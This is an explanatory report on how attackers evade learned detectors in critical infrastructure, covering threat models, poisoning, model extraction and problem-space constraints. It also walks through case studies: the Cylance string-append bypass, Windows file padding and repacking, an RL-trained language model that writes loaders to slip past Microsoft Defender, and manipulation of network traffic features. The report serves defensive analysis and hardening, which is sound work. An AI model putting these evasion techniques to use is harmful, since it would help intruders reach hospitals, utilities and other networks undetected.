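# Evasion of AI Detectors in Critical Infrastructure: Threat Models and the Case for Hardening

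## What is a learned detector, and what does it mean to evade one?

A learned detector is a computer model trained on data to decide whether an input, such as a file, a network flow, a record of sensor readings or a medical scan, should raise an alarm. An attacker evades a detector by shaping the input so that the detector gives the wrong answer, without changing the detector or its training data. Similarly, a burglar can cross a room too slowly to trip a motion sensor that is working as designed. Hospitals, utilities and network defenders all use learned detectors, and their staff base decisions on the absence of an alarm as well as on alarms.

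### Critical infrastructure and the detectors inside it

The usual American definition of critical infrastructure, which Congress wrote in 2001, covers systems and assets, physical or virtual, whose loss would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) recounts that officials found this definition hard to apply. The Department of Homeland Security's database of such assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and by then it included petting zoos as well as nuclear power plants. The European Union's directive on critical entities defines critical infrastructure as whatever an essential service needs in order to run. A service is essential if it is crucial to society, the economy, public health and safety, or the environment. A hospital, a power grid or a water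 utility can qualify under either definition.

Organisations like these run two kinds of computing. Information technology (IT) handles email, patient records and billing. Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes. OT consists mainly of industrial control systems, the computers that open valves and trip circuit breakers. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also lists building automation and transportation systems as OT.

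Many of the alerts go to a security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools that watch an organisation's networks and handle alerts. *Security Operations Centers* (Dunham) quotes the research organisation MITRE, which defines a SOC as a team, while *The Evolution of Security Operations and Strategies for Building an Effective SOC* (Kaliyaperumal, 2021) uses the term for the facility that houses the team.

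An intruder who starts with an email may meet several learned detectors in turn. A mail filter scores incoming messages for spam and fraud. Endpoint protection, the software that guards each laptop and server, scores files and the behaviour of running programs. Network monitors score the traffic between machines and pass anything suspicious to the SOC.

Engineers often describe an industrial site with the Purdue model, which divides it into layers, from field devices at level 0 to the business network at levels 4 and 5. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), other US agencies and partners in six other countries, maps established and potential AI uses onto these layers. Sensors and actuators at level 0 supply the data. Some modern controllers at level 1 run small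 models to detect local anomalies. At level 2, models search data from supervisory systems for early signs of equipment trouble and alert the operators. At level 3, they analyze the site's stored records, mainly to predict maintenance needs. Threat detection that combines data from operational technology (OT) and IT runs in the business layers, as large language models usually do. Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, a NIST concept note, already include resistance to adversarial input among the features that would make plant monitoring more trustworthy.

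Unlike the other detectors, those in medical imaging look for disease rather than intruders. A model might score a scan for signs of a tumour, and a radiologist would weigh the score along with the image.

In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) count better diagnostics among AI's visible benefits, but warn that critical sectors are taking on risks that nobody yet understands well. They write that a failed model at a bank may mean an unneeded fraud alert, while a failed AI-enabled control system at a utility may cut off power or water. A detector seldom controls anything directly, so fooling one usually causes harm because people or machines then fail to act.

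### Scores, thresholds and a worked example

A detector usually reduces its input to a set of numbers, called features, and combines them into a single score. It then raises an alarm if the score is at or above a threshold.

A detector can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is an alarm on a harmless input, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that raise one. A miss is a harmful input that raises no alarm. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Choosing a threshold is difficult in security because harmless inputs vastly outnumber harmful ones. For example, a network monitor that scores a million harmless connections a day with a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent sends the SOC 1,000 false alarms a day. In a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) notes that anomaly detection in cybersecurity needs very low rates of both errors, and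 that trying to achieve this makes models more susceptible to attack.

A toy malware detector shows how evasion works. Suppose that it reads three features of a program: *a* counts actions that tamper with other software, *b* counts attempts to hide from the user, and *c* counts harmless-looking features, such as ordinary help text. It raises an alarm at 5 or more, and its formula is:

score = 3*a* + 2*b* − *c*

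A piece of malware with *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *c* = 1 scores 6 + 2 − 1 = 7, and the detector catches it. The attacker cannot lower *a* or *b* without breaking the malware, but can add help text. If this raises *c* to 4, the score falls to 6 + 2 − 4 = 4, and the detector misses the malware even though it works as before.

| Program | *a* | *b* | *c* | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware as first written | 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 | Alarm |
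| Same malware, two harmless features added | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | Alarm |
| Same malware, three harmless features added | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | Miss |
| Harmless utility | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | No alarm |
| Harmless remote-management tool | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 | False alarm |

The detector's weak point is its negative weight on *c*, which it learned because the harmless programs in its training data had more of these features than the malware did. But help text does not make a program harmless, and an attacker can add it with almost no effort. Lowering the threshold to 4 would catch the altered malware but also flag the harmless utility, and the attacker could respond by adding one more feature. Dropping *c* from the formula would defeat this particular trick but would also cause false alarms.

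Real attackers can also change some features of their input but not others. *Evasion Attack and Defense on Machine Learning Models in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Ko and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of network traffic, where the attacker has to keep a connection's protocol and duration the same for the attack to work, but can vary the flow rate or the number of acknowledgement packets.

An attacker can also evade a detector by causing false alarms. A program with *a* = 3 and nothing else scores 9, even if all its tampering is trivial, and an attacker who sends enough such programs can make the real alarms hard to find. Which approach makes sense depends on the attacker's goals and knowledge.

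### Classifiers and anomaly detectors

The toy detector is a classifier. Its developers would have trained it on many programs labelled malicious or harmless, adjusting its weights until its scores separated the two groups. A classifier tends to do well on attacks that resemble its labelled examples and less well on new kinds. It also needs labelled attacks, which are easy to find for spam and much harder to find for sabotage at a waterworks.

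An anomaly detector can work despite the shortage because it learns only from normal operation. It raises an alarm when new data differs too much from what it has learned to expect. In *Adversarial Machine Learning Beyond the Image Domain*, Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019) built one for the first stage of a water-treatment testbed. This stage has a tank with an inlet valve and two pumps to drain it. One sensor measures the flow into the tank and another measures the water level. The researchers trained a neural network on readings from normal operation to predict both sensors' next readings. The difference between the predicted and observed readings, called the residual, measures how far the plant has strayed from normal.

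A single odd reading may be noise, so the detector adds up residuals over a sliding window of 100 predictions. The sum *C* for deviations on the high side grows at each time step *t* as follows:

*C*(*t*) = *C*(*t* − 1) + max(0, *r*(*t*) − *μ* − *σ*)

Here *r*(*t*) is the current residual, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the residuals on the training data. Suppose *μ* is 0 and *σ* is 0.1. A residual of 0.08 then adds nothing to the sum. A residual of 0.3 adds 0.2, and eight of those in a row bring the sum from 0 to 1.6, just above the threshold of 1.5 that Zizzo and colleagues set for the flow sensor. A second sum tracks low deviations in the same way. With these thresholds, the flow sensor's sums produced two false alarms on the training data. On the test data, the detector caught all three attacks in the stretch the researchers examined: one to overflow the tank,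 one to burst a pipe and one to let the water run too low.

An anomaly detector does not rely on a list of known attacks, so it can catch new ones, but it may also flag unfamiliar but harmless changes. CISA warns that changes to a production process can make a model less accurate because its training data did not include them.

The attacker's task also differs. An attacker can evade a classifier by looking less like the known attacks or more like the harmless examples, but evading the water-plant detector requires making its predictions match the observations. Zizzo and colleagues tested this on recorded data from the overflow attack, giving a simulated attacker control over the actuator readings that reach the detector and full knowledge of both the detector and the plant's behavior. The attacker chose false readings that led the network to predict roughly what the sensors were showing during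 the overflow. The sums for both sensors stayed below their thresholds. The researchers acknowledge that the test favored the attacker. It also used recorded data, so no operator could step in.

### Poisoning, model theft and ordinary hacking

The attack in that experiment was evasion because the attacker changed the detector's input, not the detector itself. NIST classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen, and so does *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a draft by Hamin and four co-authors that NIST opened for comment in November. Evasion happens at deployment, after training.

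In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds bad examples to the training data or tampers with the model's parameters during training, so the detector is already faulty when it goes into use. In the toy detector, bad examples might lower the weight on *a* from 3 to 1. The original malware would then score 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 and pass without any disguise. A backdoor attack needs access during both training and use, because the attacker plants a pattern during training and later adds that pattern to an input to get it past the detector.

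In model theft, or model extraction, an attacker sends a detector many inputs, records its answers and uses them to build a copy that behaves similarly. This leaves the detector's own answers unchanged. If the toy detector returned its scores, three queries would reveal its weights. An input with *a* = 1 and zeros elsewhere would return 3, and matching inputs for *b* and *c* would return 2 and −1. Real models have far more parameters, and many return only a verdict, so an attacker generally settles for an approximation. Even a rough copy is useful for evasion, because the attacker can test disguises on it without setting off alarms at the target.

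Ordinary hacking requires no machine learning. An intruder with administrator rights on the computer that runs the toy detector could raise the threshold from 5 to 50, delete the alerts or switch the program off. NIST leaves attacks on the host platform to traditional cybersecurity, and CISA points out that traditional measures such as access control, auditing and encryption still apply to AI systems. An attacker may well need both hacking and evasion skills. At a real water plant, the attacker would first have to break into the channel that carries the actuator readings. Evasion begins when false readings reach a detector that is still in working order.

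### Early history

Spam filters were among the first targets. According to NIST, Dalvi and colleagues in 2004, and Lowd and Meek at about the same time, showed that senders could fool linear filters, which add up weighted features much as the toy detector does. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues and, independently, Biggio and colleagues found an effective method that also worked on neural networks. It uses the gradient, a list of how fast the model's output changes as each input number changes. For the toy detector the gradient of the score is simply the weights, (3, 2, −1), so raising *c* lowers the score. In a neural network the gradient differs from input to input, but an attacker who has the model can calculate it and then change every pixel of a picture slightly in the direction that pushes the model most strongly toward a wrong answer. Szegedy and colleagues gave the name adversarial examples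 to inputs altered on purpose to make a model misjudge them. The alterations can be too small for a person to notice. NIST counted more than 11,000 references on attacks against machine learning between 2021 and July 2024. Much of the early work dealt with images, where an attacker can change any pixel a little. Zizzo and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that attackers on a network have less freedom, since some fields in a packet are encrypted and changing others produces a malformed packet that makes the attack fail.

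## What must a threat model for a detector state?

A threat model for a detector should state the attacker's goal, knowledge, access to the detector's outputs, position in the network, ability to alter inputs, and budget. Any claim that the detector resists evasion depends on these assumptions, because a detector that stops an attacker with a single guess may fail against one who owns a copy of it. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, call threat modelling the first step in securing any system, in which designers work out who might want to abuse the system, what those people could do and how serious the result would be.

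### Goals

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2, groups attacks by whether they damage a system's availability, its integrity or the privacy of its data. Evasion damages integrity because the detector keeps running but gives answers that suit the attacker. The attacker may want to hide an attack or to set off false alarms. Many false alarms also make a detector less available in practice, since analysts run out of time and begin to discount its alarms.

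MITRE lists the two goals as separate techniques. *Evade AI Model* covers getting past AI-based malware detection or network scanning as a step toward a conventional cyberattack. *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data* covers inputs that increase the number of detections so that analysts waste time on them.

The attacker's goal determines what counts as success. If a network monitor already produces 1,000 false alarms a day, an attacker who wants to double the analysts' workload has to cause another 1,000 every day, while one who wants to smuggle in a single program needs only one miss. It also matters whether the attacker can use any harmful input or needs a particular one. A spammer can rely on the messages that get past a filter, but someone who wants to overflow a particular tank has to get that specific attack past the detector.

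### Knowledge

A white-box attacker knows everything about the detector, including its training data and internal structure. Few real attackers know this much. According to NIST, researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test a system against the worst case, and the attacker in such a test should also know about any defences. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the detector works, but may be able to send it inputs and see its outputs.

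Many attackers have partial knowledge of the detector, and NIST calls their attacks gray-box. They may know the type of model but not its parameters, or they may know which features it uses. Knowing the features matters especially in cybersecurity and healthcare, where developers often extract features from the raw data before training a model.

The toy malware detector computes 3*a* + 2*b* − *c* and raises an alarm at 5 or more. A white-box attacker knows the three weights and the threshold, and can calculate which disguise takes the least effort. A gray-box attacker might know only that the detector counts harmless-looking features such as help text. A black-box attacker would have to discover even that by trial and error.

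### Access to answers

In a query attack, the attacker sends trial inputs to the detector and learns from its outputs. This is much easier if the detector returns a score. For example, adding one piece of help text to the toy malware lowers its score from 7 to 6, so the attacker knows at once that help text works. An attacker can estimate the gradient of a neural network without access to its internals by changing each feature slightly and recording how the score changes.

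If the detector returns only a verdict, the attacker learns less from each query, because a change that brings an input closer to evading detection has no visible effect until the verdict flips. The Boundary Attack, a published method, works around this by taking random steps along the border between the two verdicts and discarding those that end on the wrong side. According to NIST, recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That is a small number for a public cloud service, but each query to a hospital's network monitor could expose the attacker.

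An attacker can carry out a transfer attack without seeing any of the target detector's outputs. The attacker trains a substitute model, uses full knowledge of its internals to develop an attack on it, and then uses that attack on the real detector. This can succeed because models trained for the same task often learn similar boundaries between classes.

How well an attack built on a substitute model succeeds depends on the substitute. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) objected that most earlier experiments gave attacker and defender the same data. They trained image classifiers on pictures from two search engines, varying the model architecture and the proportions of the two classes, and ran about 13,000 tests. Attacks weakened when the substitute and the target differed in any of these respects. The tasks were simple, such as telling cats from dogs, so the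 loss may be larger or smaller for malware or sensor data. An attacker without inside knowledge would still not know beforehand how closely the substitute matches the target.

### Position, permitted changes and budget

A threat model for a detector must state what access the attacker has. Someone who sends malware by email can start from anywhere, but an attacker trying to evade a network intrusion detector is usually already inside the network. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the attacker controls at least one machine on the monitored network and wants to spread undetected. To falsify sensor readings, an attacker has to reach the sensor, the channel that carries its data or the physical process.

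The attacker's position limits what they can alter. Evtimov and colleagues compare a cloud service that accepts uploaded pictures with a camera that watches a real scene. An attacker using the cloud service can replace every pixel, while one in front of the camera has to project a false image or build a deceptive object, which takes more skill and often more money.

NIST lists six capabilities that attacks on machine learning may require. Evasion requires control over the data that reaches the trained detector, and query attacks also require access to its outputs. The other four concern the training data, its labels, the model's parameters and its source code. A threat model for evasion should state that the attacker cannot change any of these four things.

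A threat model must state the attacker's budget, which includes time, money, skill and the number of attempts. Suppose that each disguised file has a 1 per cent chance of passing a detector, independently of the others. An attacker who can send 100 files then has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through. If the system locks the attacker out after 10 attempts, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. Evtimov and colleagues, who had full access to deployed systems at Microsoft, found that attackers seldom succeeded on the first try even when they knew all the software and the model's parameters. They therefore suggest that a system stop answering after several bad inputs.

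A threat model should include attackers with small budgets, because simple techniques can work. NIST describes an analysis of 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring images rather than mathematical optimisation.

### What MITRE ATLAS adds

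NIST's taxonomy classifies attacks, while MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) catalogues the steps an attacker might take and links them to evidence. Its 16 tactics are the aims an attacker pursues during a campaign, such as reconnaissance or password theft. Fourteen have counterparts in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional attacks. The other two are AI Model Access, which ranges from full knowledge of a model to access to the place its data comes from, and AI Attack Staging, which includes training a substitute model and preparing adversarial examples. Attackers can do some of this staging on their own computers, where defenders have little chance to interfere.

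ATLAS also labels each technique by maturity, using the definitions in MITRE's *Updates* (2025). A Feasible technique has worked in research. A Demonstrated technique has worked in a red-team exercise, in which friendly experts play the attacker, or in another demonstration on a realistic system. A Realized technique is one that a hostile actor has used in a real incident. MITRE rates collecting public models, datasets and related material as Realized, but using journal and conference papers only as Feasible.

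These labels help a defender decide which attackers to take seriously, but they describe techniques in general, not the risk to a particular plant or hospital. The size of the catalogue is also a poor guide to that risk. MITRE (2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and over 20 new case studies from its Secure AI project, which expanded coverage of language models and AI agents.

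### Evasion as a constrained search

Once the threat model is complete, evasion becomes a search problem. Let *x* be the features of the original input, *δ* the change to them, *s* the detector's score and *τ* its alarm threshold. The attacker wants to:

minimise the size of *δ*, subject to *s*(*x* + *δ*) < *τ* and *x* + *δ* being valid

For the original toy malware, *x* is (2, 1, 1). If every change were valid, the smallest solution would be to lower *a* by one. Since that would break the malware, the smallest valid solution is to raise *c* by three.

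For images, the size of *δ* usually measures how much the pixels change, which is a rough guide to whether a person would notice. Size matters less for software, because a program can gain a lot of code without looking odd to its user. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) therefore search instead for the valid change that lowers the score most. An attacker may prefer a wide margin below the threshold, in case the real detector differs slightly from the one used in planning.

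Evtimov and colleagues object more broadly to size limits, arguing that most real attackers either cannot make tiny, precise changes or have no reason to restrict themselves to them. A guarantee against small changes to an image therefore does not protect against an attacker who shows the camera a different image.

### Feature space and problem space

The search above takes place in feature space, among the numbers a model takes as input, but an attacker has to work in problem space, with real files, packets or physical processes. Software can easily turn a file into features. Turning features back into a file is harder, because many different files can produce the same features and some combinations of features don't correspond to any possible file.

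Pierazzi and colleagues set out four conditions for a real attack. The attacker must have a way to make the change. The altered object must keep its function, look plausible to a person, and survive preprocessing (the automatic cleaning of data before a model reads it). The table applies these conditions to three kinds of input.

| Condition | File | Network traffic | Sensor series |
|---|---|---|---|
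| Available change | The attacker can add code, but removing code may break the program | The attacker can delay or pad traffic from machines under their control | The attacker can alter only the readings or equipment within reach |
| Preserved function | The malware still does its harm | The connection still carries the commands or stolen data | The process still moves towards the state that the attacker wants |
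| Plausibility | An analyst would take the file for an ordinary program | Sizes and timings resemble normal use | Readings stay within range and agree with pumps, valves and other sensors |
| Survival of preprocessing | The disguise remains after a tool strips out unused code | The disguise remains after software summarises packets into flow records | The disguise remains after smoothing and noise removal |

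Editing the numbers that describe network traffic can produce a record that no real connection could match. A flow record summarises a connection, including its duration and the amount of data. In feature space, an attacker can make the connection longer by editing one number. In problem space, as Apruzzese and colleagues explain, the attacker has to rewrite the malware so that it pauses between messages. Other features then change too. If a connection carries 6,000 bytes in 10 seconds, its rate is 600 bytes per second, and stretching it to 60 seconds lowers the rate to 100. A record in which only the duration has been edited still lists the old rate, so it describes a connection that cannot exist. A record with a TCP packet larger than 64 kilobytes is also impossible.

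Physical laws impose similar limits on sensor data. If a tank with a floor area of 2 square metres gains 0.1 cubic metres of water a minute, its level must rise by half a metre in 10 minutes. An attacker who freezes the level reading but leaves the flow readings alone creates a combination that no working tank could produce. A detector that checks each sensor separately might miss this, but one that compares them could raise an alarm. To fool the second detector, the attacker would need to control more channels.

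Changes to real objects also have side effects. Suppose that the help text in the toy example comes with code to display it, and that the detector counts this code as one attempt to hide from the user. Adding three pieces of help text then raises *c* from 1 to 4, but also raises *b* from 1 to 2. The score is 6 + 4 − 4 = 6, and the alarm still sounds. The attacker now needs five pieces of help text instead of three. Pierazzi and colleagues write these side effects as *η*. If *z* is the original object, *T* a series of changes to it and *φ* the step that turns objects into features, the search becomes:

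minimise *s*(*φ*(*T*(*z*))) = *s*(*x* + *δ* + *η*), subject to *T*(*z*) meeting all four conditions

For most software, the attacker cannot calculate *η* in advance and has to try changes and measure the result.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove two results about how a detector's features relate to real objects. First, if no permitted change to the features fools the detector, no real object will fool it either. The converse does not hold, because a set of features that fools the detector may not correspond to any valid object. Second, an attacker who can build a valid object for every permitted set of features is sure to succeed if any of those sets fools the detector. An attacker can come close to this with digital images, by setting each pixel separately, but seldom with programs. Experiments that alter only the features can therefore exaggerate the danger. If such an experiment fails to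 fool the detector, the result is reassuring only if the search was thorough and its limits were no stricter than those a real attacker faces.

Real attacks are possible despite these obstacles. Pierazzi and colleagues transplanted code from harmless Android apps into malicious ones, using a collection of about 170,000 apps. The added code never ran, so the malware behaved as before. Every app that their tools modified without an error evaded both DREBIN, a well-known malware classifier, and a hardened version of it. Modifying an app took a few minutes on average. The experiment shows that valid disguises exist, but the attacker had perfect knowledge of the classifier, and an outsider might not find them as easily.

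### How much access do attackers really have?

Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that many published attacks on network intrusion detectors assume too much. Organisations keep the detector and its training data on well-protected machines, and an attacker who had taken over those machines would have little need for evasion. However, a skilled attacker can guess some of the features the detector uses, because most network detectors rely on similar information, such as connection duration and the number of bytes.

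Feedback is also hard to get. The detector sends its alerts to the security staff, not to the attacker, and each trial input creates more suspicious traffic. If the system automatically blocks traffic it flags, the attacker can learn something from which messages fail to arrive. The attacker could also buy the same commercial product and test it in private, but would first have to find out which product the target uses and imitate the target's network. Detectors on users' own devices are easier to test. Researchers could test as many web pages as they liked against a phishing detector built into Chrome, and they disguised a malicious page so that its score fell from 0.99 to 0.45.

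Apruzzese and colleagues consider the most realistic attacker to be one who alters real traffic with partial knowledge of the detector's features, no feedback and no access to the training data. Such an attacker can still weaken a detector. In one experiment they review, changes to the contents of network traffic cut the detection rate from 99.9 to 70 per cent without any queries. In another, an automated attacker with access to a botnet detector's outputs evaded it in almost 80 per cent of cases after dozens of queries. The experiments used different detectors and data, so comparing their results does not show how much feedback helps an attacker.

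In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry about outsiders' access to their models. About a third (32.8 per cent) said that outsiders could only submit inputs and see outputs. A quarter (25.1 per cent) gave outsiders no access. The conditions for black-box evasion existed in 34.6 per cent of cases, and those for white-box evasion in only 4.1 per cent.

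Respondents often allowed very few queries or set no limit. Of the respondents, 36.5 per cent allowed none, about 16 per cent allowed fewer than 100, and about as many set no limit. Only 4.8 per cent allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range needed by eight of the black-box attacks that Grosse and colleagues used for comparison. Attacks that need fewer than 100 queries, or none, would therefore threaten many more systems.

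These figures are a rough guide to critical infrastructure. About 16 per cent of the respondents' companies were in healthcare and 14 per cent in cybersecurity. The survey covered all kinds of AI models, not only detectors, and many respondents skipped questions. Most importantly, respondents described the access their companies knowingly allow, and an intruder with an employee's password could have more.

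### One detector under two threat models

Suppose a utility tests the toy detector on ten malicious programs with scores of 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 10 and 12. Without disguise, all ten set off the alarm. The utility then considers two attackers.

| | Weak threat model | Strong threat model |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Hide a malicious program | Hide a malicious program |
| Knowledge | A guess that help text lowers the score | The full formula and threshold |
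| Access to answers | None | Unlimited tests on a private copy |
| Position | Outside, sending email | In control of one office computer |
| Permitted changes | Up to two harmless features | Up to six harmless features |
| Budget | One attempt per program | Several weeks of work |
| Programs detected | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The weak attacker can lower each score by two, which hides only the programs that began at 5 and 6. The strong attacker can lower each score by six, and only the program that began at 12 still sets off the alarm.

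Keeping the formula secret makes no difference to these results. An attacker who knew it but could add only two features would still hide two programs, while one who added six features without knowing it would hide nine. The limit on changes provides all the protection, so the utility would need evidence that real attackers face such a limit. Without that evidence, a supplier could correctly report the detector as 80 per cent robust by assuming a limit of two features, and a competitor could correctly report 10 per cent by assuming a limit of six.

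## How are malware and network intrusion detectors evaded?

Attackers evade malware detectors mainly by adding harmless material to a program, and network detectors by changing the timing, size or number of the packets they send. Malware is usually easier to disguise than network traffic because an attacker can change a program file in many ways without affecting what the program does, and can often buy the detector and test disguises on it in private. An intruder on a monitored network can change fewer things and seldom finds out whether a change worked.

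### Why a program's bytes can change while its behaviour does not

Windows starts a program by copying parts of its file into memory and running the code there. Headers at the start of the file list where each part is, and the code and data follow in blocks called sections. Windows does not need every byte of the file. For example, each program file opens with a header for DOS, an older operating system, and much of this header is a routine that prints an error message if someone runs the program on DOS. Windows uses only two values from this header: a two-letter signature and the position of the main header. An attacker can overwrite the rest without affecting the program.

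Demetrio, Biggio and Roli (2022), in *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning*, catalogue ways to change a Windows program without breaking it. An attacker can add bytes after the end of the program, fill unused gaps between sections or insert a new section. An attacker can also move the existing sections further down the file and correct the headers to match. These changes leave the program's own code intact, but an attacker can alter that too, for instance by adding instructions that never run. All these changes must be made carefully, because one misplaced byte can stop a program from working.

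Repacking changes far more of the file. A packer compresses or encrypts the original program and attaches a small routine that restores it in memory. The stored bytes look nothing like the original, but the restored program behaves the same way. Software companies also pack harmless programs to save space or deter copying, so a detector that flagged every packed file would raise many false alarms.

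These disguises work best against static detectors, which examine a file without running it. They do not hide what the program does once it starts, so a detector that monitors running programs may still catch it.

### Tests on Windows malware detectors

Demetrio and colleagues first attacked neural networks that read a program's raw bytes. In this white-box attack, they used the gradient to choose each added byte. Adding at most 4 kilobytes lowered the networks' detection rates within 5 to 20 rounds of changes.

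One black-box query attack targeted a decision-tree model, which applies a series of tests to features extracted from the file. A genetic algorithm created many variants of a malicious program, kept the most successful and combined them to make the next batch. Because it added whole pieces of harmless programs instead of single bytes, it needed only 10 to 500 queries, while such attacks typically need tens of thousands. The added material averaged 700 kilobytes.

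The researchers then tried a transfer attack. They disguised a sample of the Petya ransomware to evade the decision-tree model and uploaded it to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many commercial products. The number of products that detected it fell from 59 to 40, although the researchers had not tuned the disguise to any of them. The test used only one sample, and two-thirds of the products that had caught the original still caught the disguised version. Demetrio and colleagues present the result as an illustration and cite earlier work in which the same attack succeeded with many other programs.

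### The Cylance bypass

Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) showed that a version of the help-text trick from the toy detector worked on Cylance, a commercial antivirus product that relied heavily on machine learning. The firm's researchers turned on detailed logging and found that the product scored each file from −1,000 (most malicious) to +1,000 (most harmless). They then reverse-engineered the software and wrote a small program that called its scoring function directly, so they could test as many files as they liked.

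The score came from a neural network with about 7,000 input features, many of which depended on strings, the pieces of text inside a file. The researchers also found a list of exceptions that could override the network's score for certain families of programs, including a popular online game. They guessed that the developers had retrained the network to accept the game, which had biased it towards the game's text. So they bought the game, extracted its strings and added them to the end of Mimikatz, a hacking tool, which raised its score from −852 to 999.

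The researchers compared the text with the strings that the network used and kept only the part that mattered, which cut the addition from about 5 megabytes to 60 kilobytes. They reported success with all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019. In a larger test, with several copies of the text added to each file, the product marked 340 of 384 malicious files (88.5 per cent) as harmless. Modified programs also ran without interference on virtual machines with the product installed.

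Finding the bypass took white-box access and considerable skill, but anyone who had the list of strings could then add it to almost any malicious program. Packers can also hide malware, but Skylight Cyber noted that they complicate an attack and cause compatibility problems.

The firm withheld some details but, as SecurityWeek reported, gave the vendor no chance to release a fix before publication. Three days later BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, replied that the issue was "not a universal bypass" and affected one anti-malware component in certain circumstances. To fix it, BlackBerry added tampering checks to the software that extracts features, changed the model to detect when some features had too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

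The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) reports a success rate of about 85 per cent for the researchers' method and 50 per cent in Cylance's internal tests. At either rate, an attacker would need little effort to find an altered file that evaded detection. The centre, which publishes warnings about software flaws, expected the fix to stop the published strings from working and make similar attacks harder, but thought attackers could almost certainly still evade detection by tampering with the remaining features. It based this view on attacks against neural networks in other fields, and knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files would make such attacks harder. The later Windows experiments suggest that file structure does not make these attacks hard enough to prevent evasion.

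BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (September 2019) announced that SE Labs, a testing company, had tried the original technique and others on the updated business product, which caught every variation. BlackBerry had commissioned the test and did not say how many files it covered. A day later, Skylight Cyber wrote that the bypass still worked on the home edition and that it could not check the business edition.

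### Training a language model to evade a commercial product

Skylight Cyber's researchers had to understand the detector before they could fool it. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error, can automate much of that work. Outflank is a company that simulates attacks to test its clients' defences. Its *Training Specialist Models* (2025) describes how Kyle Avery trained a language model to write loaders, small programs that start other code in memory. The loaders were intended to get past Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, a commercial product that protects companies' computers.

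The model had 7 billion parameters, about a hundredth as many as the large general model DeepSeek R1. It first trained on 53,000 examples written by DeepSeek R1, most of them solutions to ordinary programming problems. It then wrote loaders, and an automatic process rewarded it according to the results, including how Defender responded. The model learned from its own attempts in this second stage, so it did not need a collection of successful evasions.

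In slides for the talk, Avery (2025) put the computing cost at about $250 for the first stage and $1,100 for the second. Tom's Hardware's *AI malware can now evade Microsoft Defender* (2025) reports that the project took three months and cost about $1,500, and that the model's code evaded Defender around 8 per cent of the time.

That success rate offers less protection than it might seem to. If each attempt is independent, 20 attempts have an 81 per cent chance of producing at least one working loader. An attacker with a private copy of the product can discard the failures before sending anything to the target. However, getting a loader past Defender is only one step in an attack, and the intruder's later actions could still raise an alarm. The result dates from mid-2025, and language models have since become much better at writing code.

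### What an attacker can change in network traffic

An attacker can influence some features in a flow record by delaying packets, padding them or sending more. Other features depend on the network protocol or on the machine at the other end. The table draws on *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026), a review of research published since 2022.

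| Feature | Can the attacker change it? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps between outgoing packets | Yes, by delaying packets | Longer gaps slow the attack and usually lengthen the connection |
| Size of outgoing packets | Yes, by padding them | Padding also changes the byte count and average packet size |
| Duration | Often, by waiting between packets | It must match the gaps between packets |
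| Number of outgoing packets | Yes, by adding packets or holding some back | The attack must still work |
| Size, number and timing of replies | Only indirectly | The target machine determines them |
| Protocol number | Rarely | Some numbers have no assigned protocol, and the receiver must support the one used |
| Flags, which mark a packet's role | Rarely | A flag is either on or off, and a wrong one can make the receiver discard the packet |
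| Destination address | No | The traffic would go to a different machine |

How much an attacker can control duration depends on the attack. Wang, Ko and colleagues treat duration as fixed, which makes sense for a flood of traffic that has to overwhelm a server quickly. But an attacker copying files out of a hospital may be able to spread the transfer over several days.

Changing the content of packets is riskier because altering even a few characters of a malicious database command, for example, may make it useless. According to elShehaby and Matrawy, published attacks on network detectors rarely include a check that the altered traffic still does harm.

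### How well do attacks transfer between network detectors?

*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) tested whether malicious traffic altered to fool one detector also fools others. The data held 6.3 million flow records, about 18 per cent of them malicious, and covered 20 kinds of attack. In the threat model, the attacker has full knowledge of a substitute neural network but no access to the target detector. Alatawi used eight published methods to alter malicious records against the substitute, then tested the results on 15 models, including the substitute itself.

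On unaltered data, the models detected 87 per cent of malicious records on average. This fell to 67 per cent when the test also included altered records. The detection rate of a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, fell from 97 to 65 per cent. The rate for LightGBM, another tree-based model, fell only from 98 to 87 per cent.

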